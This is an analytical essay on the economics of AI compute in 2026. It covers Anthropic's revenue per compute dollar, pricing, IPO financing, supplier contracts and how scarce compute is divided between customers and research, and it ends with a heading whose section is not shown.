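The ratio doesn't show how much revenue an extra dollar of compute would bring in, because most of the compute goes to research and new models, which earn money later or not at all. It also makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales, roughly 20 cents on the dollar, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Fees to Anthropic's partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that sum from revenue lowers the half-year ratio from $1.82 to about $1.52.

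OpenAI's ratio has been steadier. The figures Friar published give about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two companies' ratios can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's is based on computing capacity and Anthropic's on computing cost. But OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown roughly in proportion to its compute, while Anthropic's grew much faster than its spending on compute.

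Google depends less on AI customers to pay for its compute because its advertising and cloud businesses can fund the data centres it runs and the chips it designs. Compute for its Gemini models can therefore grow before Gemini's revenue does. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with companies that have far greater financial resources, many of which own data centres or design chips.

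### What a price cut does

Cheaper models attract more use but may bring in little extra revenue. If the elasticity of use with respect to price is 1.1, in line with an estimate for the market in AI tokens, halving the price multiplies use by 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Revenue then rises by only about 7%, because each unit of use brings in half as much.

The effect on the money available for further compute can even be negative. The example below starts with $100 of revenue and $15 of serving costs, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the first half of 2026.

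| | Use | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | $100 | $15 | $85 |
| Price halves | 2.14 | $107 | $32 | $75 |
| Price and cost per token both halve | 2.14 | $107 | $16 | $91 |
| Only cost per token halves | 1.00 | $100 | $7.50 | $92.50 |

If the company halves its price but its cost per token stays the same, it needs more than twice as much serving capacity and has $10 less to spend on training and research. If its cost per token also halves, it has more to spend on them than before, but slightly less than if it had kept its original price.

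A company may still cut its price to win customers from rivals. Because customers can switch, demand for one company's product can respond more strongly to price than demand across the whole market. If the price elasticity of demand for that company's product is 3, halving the price multiplies its use by 8 and its revenue by 4. Most of this gain disappears when rivals match the cut.

Anthropic attributed Opus 5.5's 40 percent lower cost per task to a mix of lower prices and better efficiency, which it said preserved its margins. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, a cut of that size would raise revenue by about 5 percent.

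Price cuts therefore can't explain why existing customers spend nine times as much as a year ago. At the same elasticity, the price would have to fall by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Nearly all of the increase must have come from customers finding more work for the models at any given price, because the models got better, Anthropic released new products or more of the customers' staff began using the tools. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, thinks Anthropic can increase its revenue despite falling prices if the use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. In the example above, usage only barely meets that condition when nothing but the price changes. The condition is much easier to meet when the models also become more useful.

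### How expected revenue pays for compute

Investors pay for a share of future profits, so a company's valuation depends heavily on how fast they expect those profits to grow. In a standard formula, a company whose profits grow at a steady rate is worth next year's profit divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate. If next year's profit is $10 billion and investors require a 10 percent return, the company is worth $250 billion with profits growing 6 percent a year and $500 billion with profits growing 8 percent. The formula is too simple for a company that grows tenfold in a year, but such a company's valuation is at least as sensitive to expectations.

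Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in early 2025. In September they valued it at $183 billion, after its annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $5 billion in eight months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). The valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, about 22 times annualised revenue according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. At the price of its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' options, or about 19 times its annualised revenue. That multiple was about half what it had been in September 2025, but selling the same percentage of the company would raise eight times as much money, enough to buy far more compute.

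Investors' expectations can quickly change how much money a company has for computing power. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, for about $59 billion at the midpoint. The next day it set the price at $83 and sold about 956 million new shares, raising about $79.4 billion for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The extra $20 billion, which came from investors rather than customers, was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in the first nine months of the year.

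Suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. The two sales covered less than a tenth of the company, based on the $1.1 trillion valuation of outstanding shares given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic has hardly needed to spend its investors' money so far. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September and still held about $132 billion. Invested capital had to cover the early losses, but most of it has served as a reserve, which presumably makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts with a young company. A higher valuation can therefore help a company get compute even if it doesn't spend the money it raises.

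Investors and companies can also expect too little. In November 2025, Anthropic forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). It passed that figure by the end of June 2026. A company that orders capacity a year or more ahead based on such a low forecast will run short, which may be partly why Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term compute. OpenAI's plans at the time relied on outside money for longer than Anthropic's. It aimed for at least $100 billion of revenue in 2028, with a loss of $47 billion, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

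### From a contract to working chips

About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases is due by the end of 2030, and much of the rest extends to 2045. Anthropic also has agreements with no fixed amounts, which Mint puts at $150 billion to $175 billion. Tom's Hardware gives the terms of the main contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | When | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
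| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only in case of default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with full capacity expected in December 2026 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
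| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

Anthropic usually pays for computing capacity as it becomes available, so someone else has to finance the chips until then. In one arrangement, a company created for this purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which develops the chips, backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's promise to pay rent helps the new company borrow, which gives Anthropic more computing power than it could buy outright.

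Making and running the chips requires factories, buildings and electricity, which take longer to expand than a budget. Most of the world's capacity for making advanced chips is in Taiwan, largely at one company, TSMC. Anthropic is also arranging some of the infrastructure itself by buying chips and installing them in rented data centres. In September, it committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report described by Observer.

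Computing power therefore doesn't grow in proportion to spending, at least not quickly. If Anthropic relied more on short-term capacity in the third quarter than in the second, its computing power grew by less than the 77 percent rise in its bill, and the rest of the increase came from paying a higher price for the same capacity.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale included AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Google and Nvidia put in $10 billion each, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic setează prețul pe acțiune între 70 și 78 dolari*. All of these companies sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, or help make the chips it uses,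 so some of their investment may return to them as sales.

Critics call such deals circular and suspect they inflate demand. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of shares, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company later fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker loses the $4 billion it spent making the chips.

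*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025) compares the AI deals to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers provided large-scale financing for customers to buy equipment they could not otherwise have afforded. When those customers failed, the financing became bad debt and much of the apparent demand turned out to be artificial.

The deals can also be seen as ordinary vendor finance. A supplier often knows its customer's business better than a bank does, and it makes a profit on the extra sale, so it can reasonably take a risk a bank would refuse. Kshirsagar and Chen accept that vendor finance can serve legitimate purposes, but they see a problem when money moves in a circle and real demand is hard to tell from artificial demand.

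One test is whether money from outside this circle of investors and suppliers covers Anthropic's compute bills. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on compute. Amazon's investment, including the part it has not yet paid, is $33 billion, while Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. For Google, the equivalent figures are $43 billion and at least $114.5 billion, excluding the recent share purchase. Even if Anthropic spent every invested dollar with the company that invested it, it would have to find most of the money it owes them elsewhere.

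This suggests that most of the current demand is real, though some of the revenue comes from companies that also supply Anthropic or invest in it. Microsoft, for example, does both and has been one of Anthropic's largest customers. The larger payments are still to come, so we can't tell from today's revenue whether Anthropic will be able to make them.

Investment by suppliers creates a second feedback loop. At Anthropic's IPO price, Amazon and Google each held stakes in the company worth more than $100 billion, several times what they had paid. Such gains may make suppliers more willing to finance the next round of chips. A fall in Anthropic's share price would have the opposite effect on several suppliers at once.

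### The revenue-gap argument

Kshirsagar and Chen doubt that customers will ever pay enough for the compute the industry is buying. They start with the consulting firm Bain & Company's estimate that AI firms' annual revenue in 2030 will be about $800 billion less than they need. They raise that shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion because they think AI chips fail or become obsolete after only one to three years, while companies spread the cost over about five or six.

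Suppose a company buys $50 billion of hardware that lasts three years. The true cost is $16.7 billion a year, but if the company spreads it over six years, it reports only $8.3 billion a year and overstates its annual profit by $8.3 billion. Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that the major investors in AI infrastructure understate their costs by $25 billion a year in this way. They argue that this "capital subsidy" lets cloud companies and their AI partners charge low prices and lock in business customers before the real costs appear.

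The effect is smaller than it first appears because it depends on growth. A company that buys $50 billion of hardware every year will eventually report costs of $50 billion a year under either rule. Profits are overstated mainly while spending is rising, as it is now.

A bigger problem with the $1.5 trillion is how Kshirsagar and Chen calculate the revenue the industry will need. They put it at $1.74 trillion to $2.33 trillion a year, and the upper figure is exactly a yearly capital cost of $350 billion divided by a required return of 15 percent. This division is a mistake, because investors need to get their capital back, plus a return on the part still in use. If an industry spends $320 billion a year and has five years' worth of spending in use, a return of 17.5 percent on that $1.6 trillion is $280 billion. Adding the $320 billion gives $600 billion before running costs, or about a third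 of their figure. The gap could still be large, but their calculation doesn't establish its size.

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is also evidence against the revenue side of the estimate. Kshirsagar and Chen used a projection of $200 billion to $300 billion for all AI applications in 2030. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), which is between 27 and 40 percent of the projection, four years early.

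Their spending figures were probably too low as well. They assumed capital spending would be $250 billion to $300 billion in 2030, but also cited a projection that eight technology companies would invest more than $300 billion in 2025. Anthropic's commitments have since passed $900 billion. Both revenue and the spending it must cover have grown much faster than the argument allowed for.

Anthropic's five-year chip leases are some evidence that chips stay useful for longer than one to three years. Suppliers and lenders would be less likely to agree to these leases if they expected the chips to be worthless in year four. However, Anthropic must pay the rent even if the chips become obsolete, so the lenders may be relying on its promise to pay rather than on the chips' value.

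### When growth slows

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed during 2026, from $6.8 billion (144 percent) between the first and second quarters to $5.4 billion (47 percent) between the second and third. Hindustan Times (2026) describes a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, after which companies began to monitor their AI spending and set limits for their engineers. According to Cabot Wealth, the consulting firm Accenture capped its spending on Claude at $29 per employee per month, though staff can exceed the cap if they charge the cost to a specific budget.

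The slowdown may have other causes. The newsletter thezvi attributes it largely to Anthropic's models, which users liked less than OpenAI's for part of the year. Anthropic was also short of compute and may have had to turn away some business. The cause matters for the feedback loop because a shortage ends when new chips arrive and a better model can win customers back, while spending limits would weaken the link from usefulness to revenue for every AI company.

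Anthropic's figures were better in October, when its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. That is about 14 percent, and three such months would compound to 48 percent, almost the same as the third quarter's growth. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic has warned investors that growth could slow sharply.

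Growing more slowly than expected is dangerous for a company that has already ordered its compute. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, expects this to rise to $150 billion, and commits to spending $75 billion on compute in the year it expects to get there. If the forecast is right, compute takes half of its revenue. If revenue only reaches $75 billion, compute takes all of it, and the company has to draw on its savings to pay its staff. If there is enough demand for $250 billion of revenue, the company runs out of capacity and must turn customers away or pay higher prices for more compute. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold growth a year and got fivefold growth.

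Anthropic now has more protection than that remark suggests. Its commitments as of early November include about $448 billion due by the end of 2030. Its other operating costs, excluding charges for donations, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and pay out about $544 billion. The $200 billion shortfall is less than the $237 billion it has in cash, short-term investments and proceeds from the November share sales. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the shortfall would be about $286 billion, and Anthropic would have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate its contracts. These estimates exclude interest, taxes and the agreements without fixed amounts.

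Avoiding bankruptcy is much easier than keeping the loop going. Anthropic's fixed commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, three times its rate of compute spending in the third quarter. The company would need about $230 billion in annual revenue to keep compute spending to no more than half of revenue, as it did in the second quarter. That is nearly three times its October revenue rate. Understanding AI (2026) suggests that Anthropic could easily pay for its commitments if exponential growth continued for another year, but could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation.

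In a slowdown, the new machines would still arrive, and Anthropic would have to pay for most of them even if they sat idle. Anthropic and rivals with similar contracts would therefore be tempted to cut prices to fill their machines. With a market-wide elasticity of 1.1, halving prices everywhere would raise the industry's revenue by only 7 percent, far too little to cover a large shortfall. The extra compute could still produce better models, which might restart growth if they arrived before the money ran out.

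New companies might be able to buy some of the idle capacity at low prices, as they could with long-lived equipment after the telecommunications bust of 2001. Kshirsagar and Chen don't expect the same opportunity in AI, because surplus chips would soon be obsolete. If the chips remain useful for five years or more, new companies would have longer to use them.

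## How scarce computing power is divided

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have had too few machines, and Anthropic expects to buy still more short-term capacity soon, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A developer short of computing power must decide each month how much to give to serving customers, training its next model, running research experiments and letting its own staff use its models. Serving customers brings in revenue now, while the other uses can improve later models.

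### Equal value at the margin

A company gets the most out of a fixed amount of compute when the last unit is worth the same in each use. Suppose a unit is a thousand chips for a month. If the last unit serving customers brings in $3 million and the last unit running experiments is worth $4 million, the company gains $1 million by moving a unit from customers to experiments. As it moves more, it turns away better-paying customers and runs short of promising experiments, so the two values converge until moving another unit gains nothing.

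This rule is hard to apply because research pays off later. Suppose the last unit of computing power used for experiments will bring in $5 million, but only after 18 months, while the last unit used to serve customers brings in $3 million now. If the company discounts future money at 30 percent a year, the $5 million is worth $3.4 million today, and experiments should get more computing power. At 60 percent it is worth $2.5 million, and customers should get more. A young company that might run out of cash could defend either rate. The $5 million is also a guess, since nobody knows which experiments will work or what rivals will have released by then.

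Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how highly it values research. In the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers, yet it used most of its compute for other purposes, even though customers wanted more than it could supply. If it follows the rule, it expects the last dollar it spends on research compute to be worth as much as a dollar spent on the business it turned away. That business was probably worth much less than $7 per dollar, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for heavier use, and limiting that use loses revenue only if the subscriber leaves.

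The best split also changes over the day, because a training run can wait until night but a programmer wants an answer within seconds. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic used most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier to serve users. The company ran training on some of them in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers came back.

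### Measured splits

The best estimate of OpenAI's compute spending is already old. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The estimate leaves out whatever Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

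Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on reported projections of $4.1 billion for training and a 40 percent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Together these come to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion Anthropic later disclosed for all its compute that year. The half-year figures below are from Tom's Hardware, which used Anthropic's prospectus and estimated the cost of free access to Claude.

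| Company and period | Serving paying customers | Free access | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | included in serving | about 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at most 5% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about 40% | not separated | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at most 7% | at least 66% |

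Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. By these estimates, about 71 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and only 21 percent to serving paying customers, although revenue grew 14-fold. The extra revenue therefore mostly paid for improving the models. These shares measure dollars rather than computing power, and a dollar buys less computing power in short-term capacity than under a long contract.

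Few comparable figures exist for other companies. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but these figures don't show what share of its compute has gone to inference more recently. Google and Meta use their machines for advertising, cloud customers and AI research. Epoch AI (2026) could estimate only that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

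### Training runs, experiments and algorithms

Only a small part of research compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give a cost of about $130 million and the high figures about $1.2 billion, so even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, with a range of 6 to 24 percent, excluding its Hailuo video models. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, failed runs and making training data.

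Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). On H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent at least 40 times that on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

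Kaplan's other evidence is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
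| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining, but o3 scored 12 points higher. The main difference was reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet similarly rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in pretraining loss.

This is good evidence that capability can rise a lot without better pretraining. It is weaker evidence about the role of algorithms, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and companies find better algorithms by running experiments on many chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his claims can be true if a company gains more by using extra compute to search for better methods than by using it for one bigger run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 partly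 because OpenAI also faced strong market pressure and didn't want to wait for a larger run.

### Internal use as deployment

A company also deploys a model when its own staff use it. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Customers don't pay for this use, but it speeds up the company's research. Its true cost includes any sales it displaces. At Anthropic's ratio of running costs to sales for the first half of 2026, staff use that costs $15 to run could displace about $100 of sales when customers are waiting for computing power. It displaces almost no sales when it runs at night on machines that would otherwise be idle.

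Some independent evidence suggests that the return is large. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its best guess was that AI had sped up the research. It warned that the gain might not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

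A company that runs more AI systems as researchers also needs more compute for their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, estimated that a leading company in 2027 would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. Internal use can therefore leave less compute for customers, both because the models need it to run and because testing their ideas requires more.

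Companies can deliberately weaken this link. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides whether work counts as capabilities research or as safety research, which is exempt. Competition discourages such delays. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

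### Which users get access

When use is metered, scarce computing power is rationed in large part by price. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over 21 working days, that limit comes to $6,300, 315 times the price of a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription. If one of these engineers and a ChatGPT subscriber needed the same scarce machines and only price mattered, the engineer would get them.

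Subscriptions don't charge for each extra request, so companies limit how much subscribers can use. Anthropic cut its quotas during peak hours and offered users incentives to work at other times. Companies have mostly kept basic subscription prices unchanged and added more expensive tiers for heavy users, such as OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro. A company can also drop a whole product. OpenAI shelved its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute, according to Ojha in *The Compute Crunch*.

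Observer reported that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its strongest models, only to organisations vetted through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anyone can use the other variant, Claude Fable 5.2, so a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the restriction. A company can still lose customers by withholding a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

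Epoch AI expects scarcity to push everyday users towards smaller models while coders and other high-value customers pay for the largest. People who need a top model for work that earns little would lose the most. Other everyday users may hardly notice, because small models soon match what the largest could do before. Free users had not clearly lost out by mid-2026. Their share of Anthropic's compute was at most 5 percent in the first half of 2025 and at most 7 percent a year later, though the true share may not have risen.

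### How congestion limits growth

Serving many users at once is efficient up to a point. The chips must read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can serve a whole batch of users. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, total output rises as users are added, up to about 870 at once if each request contains 8,000 tokens. Beyond that, adding users only slows everyone's answers. If each request contains 25,000 tokens, as is common in automated programming, the limit falls to 130 users. A customer who moves from short questions to programming can therefore cause far more congestion without sending more requests.

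Scarce computing power creates a balancing loop. More users bring slower answers, tighter usage limits and higher chip prices, and some customers then use the system less or move to a rival.

The link between AI use and computing power was visible in spring 2026. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter roughly quadrupled between January and March. Claude's website was unavailable for nearly eight hours over 30 days (98.92 percent uptime) in figures collected by Alderson. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, argued in a leaked memo that Anthropic had bought too little compute and that its customers faced throttling and poor reliability as a result.

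Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, though congestion may have reduced that growth. Amodei had indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute.

The third-quarter slowdown fits the balancing loop better, since use of Codex was soaring at about the same time. But it also fits Zvi's rival explanation, that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and had problems with the data-retention terms for Fable. Anthropic's strong October came just after it released Opus 5.5, which seems to support Zvi, but Opus 5.5 was also cheaper to run, so it would have relieved a shortage too. Separating the explanations would require data on whether customers left soon after Anthropic tightened its limits and came back when it loosened them, which Anthropic hasn't published.

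Congestion at one AI company reduces total use only if its rivals also lack spare compute or customers give up, because a customer who leaves Claude for Codex still uses compute. Congestion at the leader therefore tends to even out market shares before it slows the growth of the whole market. In the market-share model above, it pushes *k* below 1. A leader that has secured much more compute than its rivals avoids this, which is the advantage OpenAI claimed in the memo.

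### Whether smarter models will make compute dearer

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year at current prices, while the world's capacity to produce them from a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand that starts at a fifth of capacity would catch up in about 18 months. The starting ratio is very uncertain. Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

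The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about prices in a blog post that he gave himself two hours to write. He noted that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and laboratories' compute only threefold. The gap has to come from somewhere, as this identity shows:

revenue = quantity of compute × share used for serving × price of compute ÷ (1 − margin)

Here the margin is the fraction of revenue left after serving costs. If compute triples and revenue grows tenfold, the other terms must together contribute a factor of 3.3.

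| If only this changes | It has to go |
|---|---|
| Margin | from 80% to 94% |
| Share of compute used for serving | from 27% to 90% |
| Price of compute | to 3.3 times its old level |

Dwarkesh Patel thinks a margin of around 95 percent sounds "quite crazy", and laboratories don't want to give up research to serve more customers. He therefore expects much of the adjustment to come from the price of compute, which had already begun to rise. The spot price, paid for chips rented at short notice, was more than 40 percent above its February low. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, which he estimated was roughly twice the spot price.

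He also argues that if one H100 could do the work of a good software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price. Expensive compute would favour the best models. Suppose a weak model needs two chip-hours for a job that a better one does in one. The better model's owner can charge up to $2 extra for the job if a chip-hour costs $2, and up to $20 extra if it costs $20. A newcomer without revenue would also have to bid against companies that earn far more from each chip.

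The argument depends heavily on tenfold revenue growth, which Dwarkesh Patel admits may not last. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. If compute tripled, revenue per unit of compute would have to grow only about 1.6-fold, which a rise in the margin from 80 to 87 percent would cover. Compute may also grow faster than he assumes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, though part of that growth is due to higher prices. He believes the share of compute used for inference has been rising, but at Anthropic it fell.

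The $250,000 figure is what a chip might earn in one very good use. A chip's rent depends on what the last renter will pay, which falls if chips outnumber the valuable jobs for them. Dwarkesh Patel replies that extra skilled workers usually create new work, as economists generally find with immigration, but he concedes that the supply of AI workers might grow too fast for this to hold. One of his readers adds that drug trials and other physical steps can't speed up just because software engineers are plentiful. Another points to Chinese open-weight models, which offer similar services at a fraction of the price and so limit what the leading AI companies can charge.

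Efficiency also eases scarcity. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is still well short of tenfold growth in demand, but part of that demand exists because agents became cheaper.

Supply is the strongest part of his case. He breaks the threefold annual growth in compute into factors of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking factory capacity away from phones and other devices. The last factor can't continue for long, because AI was already using 60 percent of one leading manufacturing process and would reach 86 percent by the end of 2027. Without it, compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the leading laboratories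 could still grow faster than the total supply for a while by outbidding other users, who would then bear most of the shortage.

### Compute saved by AI

AI can also relieve the shortage by making better use of existing machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one important piece of Gemini's low-level code 23 percent faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, so the code must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip as well.

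OpenAI made a larger saving when it cut serving costs by 20 percent with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. If serving takes a quarter of a company's compute, a 20 percent cut frees about 5 percent of the total. Engineers worked with the model, so how much the model itself contributed is unknown.

For a company whose compute triples every year, saving 0.7 percent of it equals about two days of growth, and saving 5 percent equals about 17 days. Repeated savings matter much more. A company that saved 5 percent every month would get 1.85 times as much work from the same machines after a year. If customers are waiting, the company can use the freed machines at once, and the shortage returns as soon as new demand fills them.

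## How use of a system helps to improve it

People who use an AI system show its maker which outputs work, and the maker can train the next version on that information. This data loop doesn't depend on revenue. A free product can provide training data, while a company with high sales may get little of it if its contracts forbid training on customers' work.

### From a keystroke to a new model

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of such a loop. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor logs which suggestions people accept.

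Cursor turns the log into a training signal by giving each action a score, called a reward. Suppose it wants to show only suggestions with at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. It can award 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. On average, a suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15, so the model scores better by not showing it. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size.

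Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The method needs examples produced by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to judge answers, and released a new model every few months.

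The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly become better at withholding bad ones. For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept 25 of 79, with 54 unwanted suggestions instead of 75.

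Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from user interactions. Before releasing each version, Cursor tests whether it has become worse. In randomised comparisons involving Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't say how many rounds of training they took.

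### Where the loop breaks

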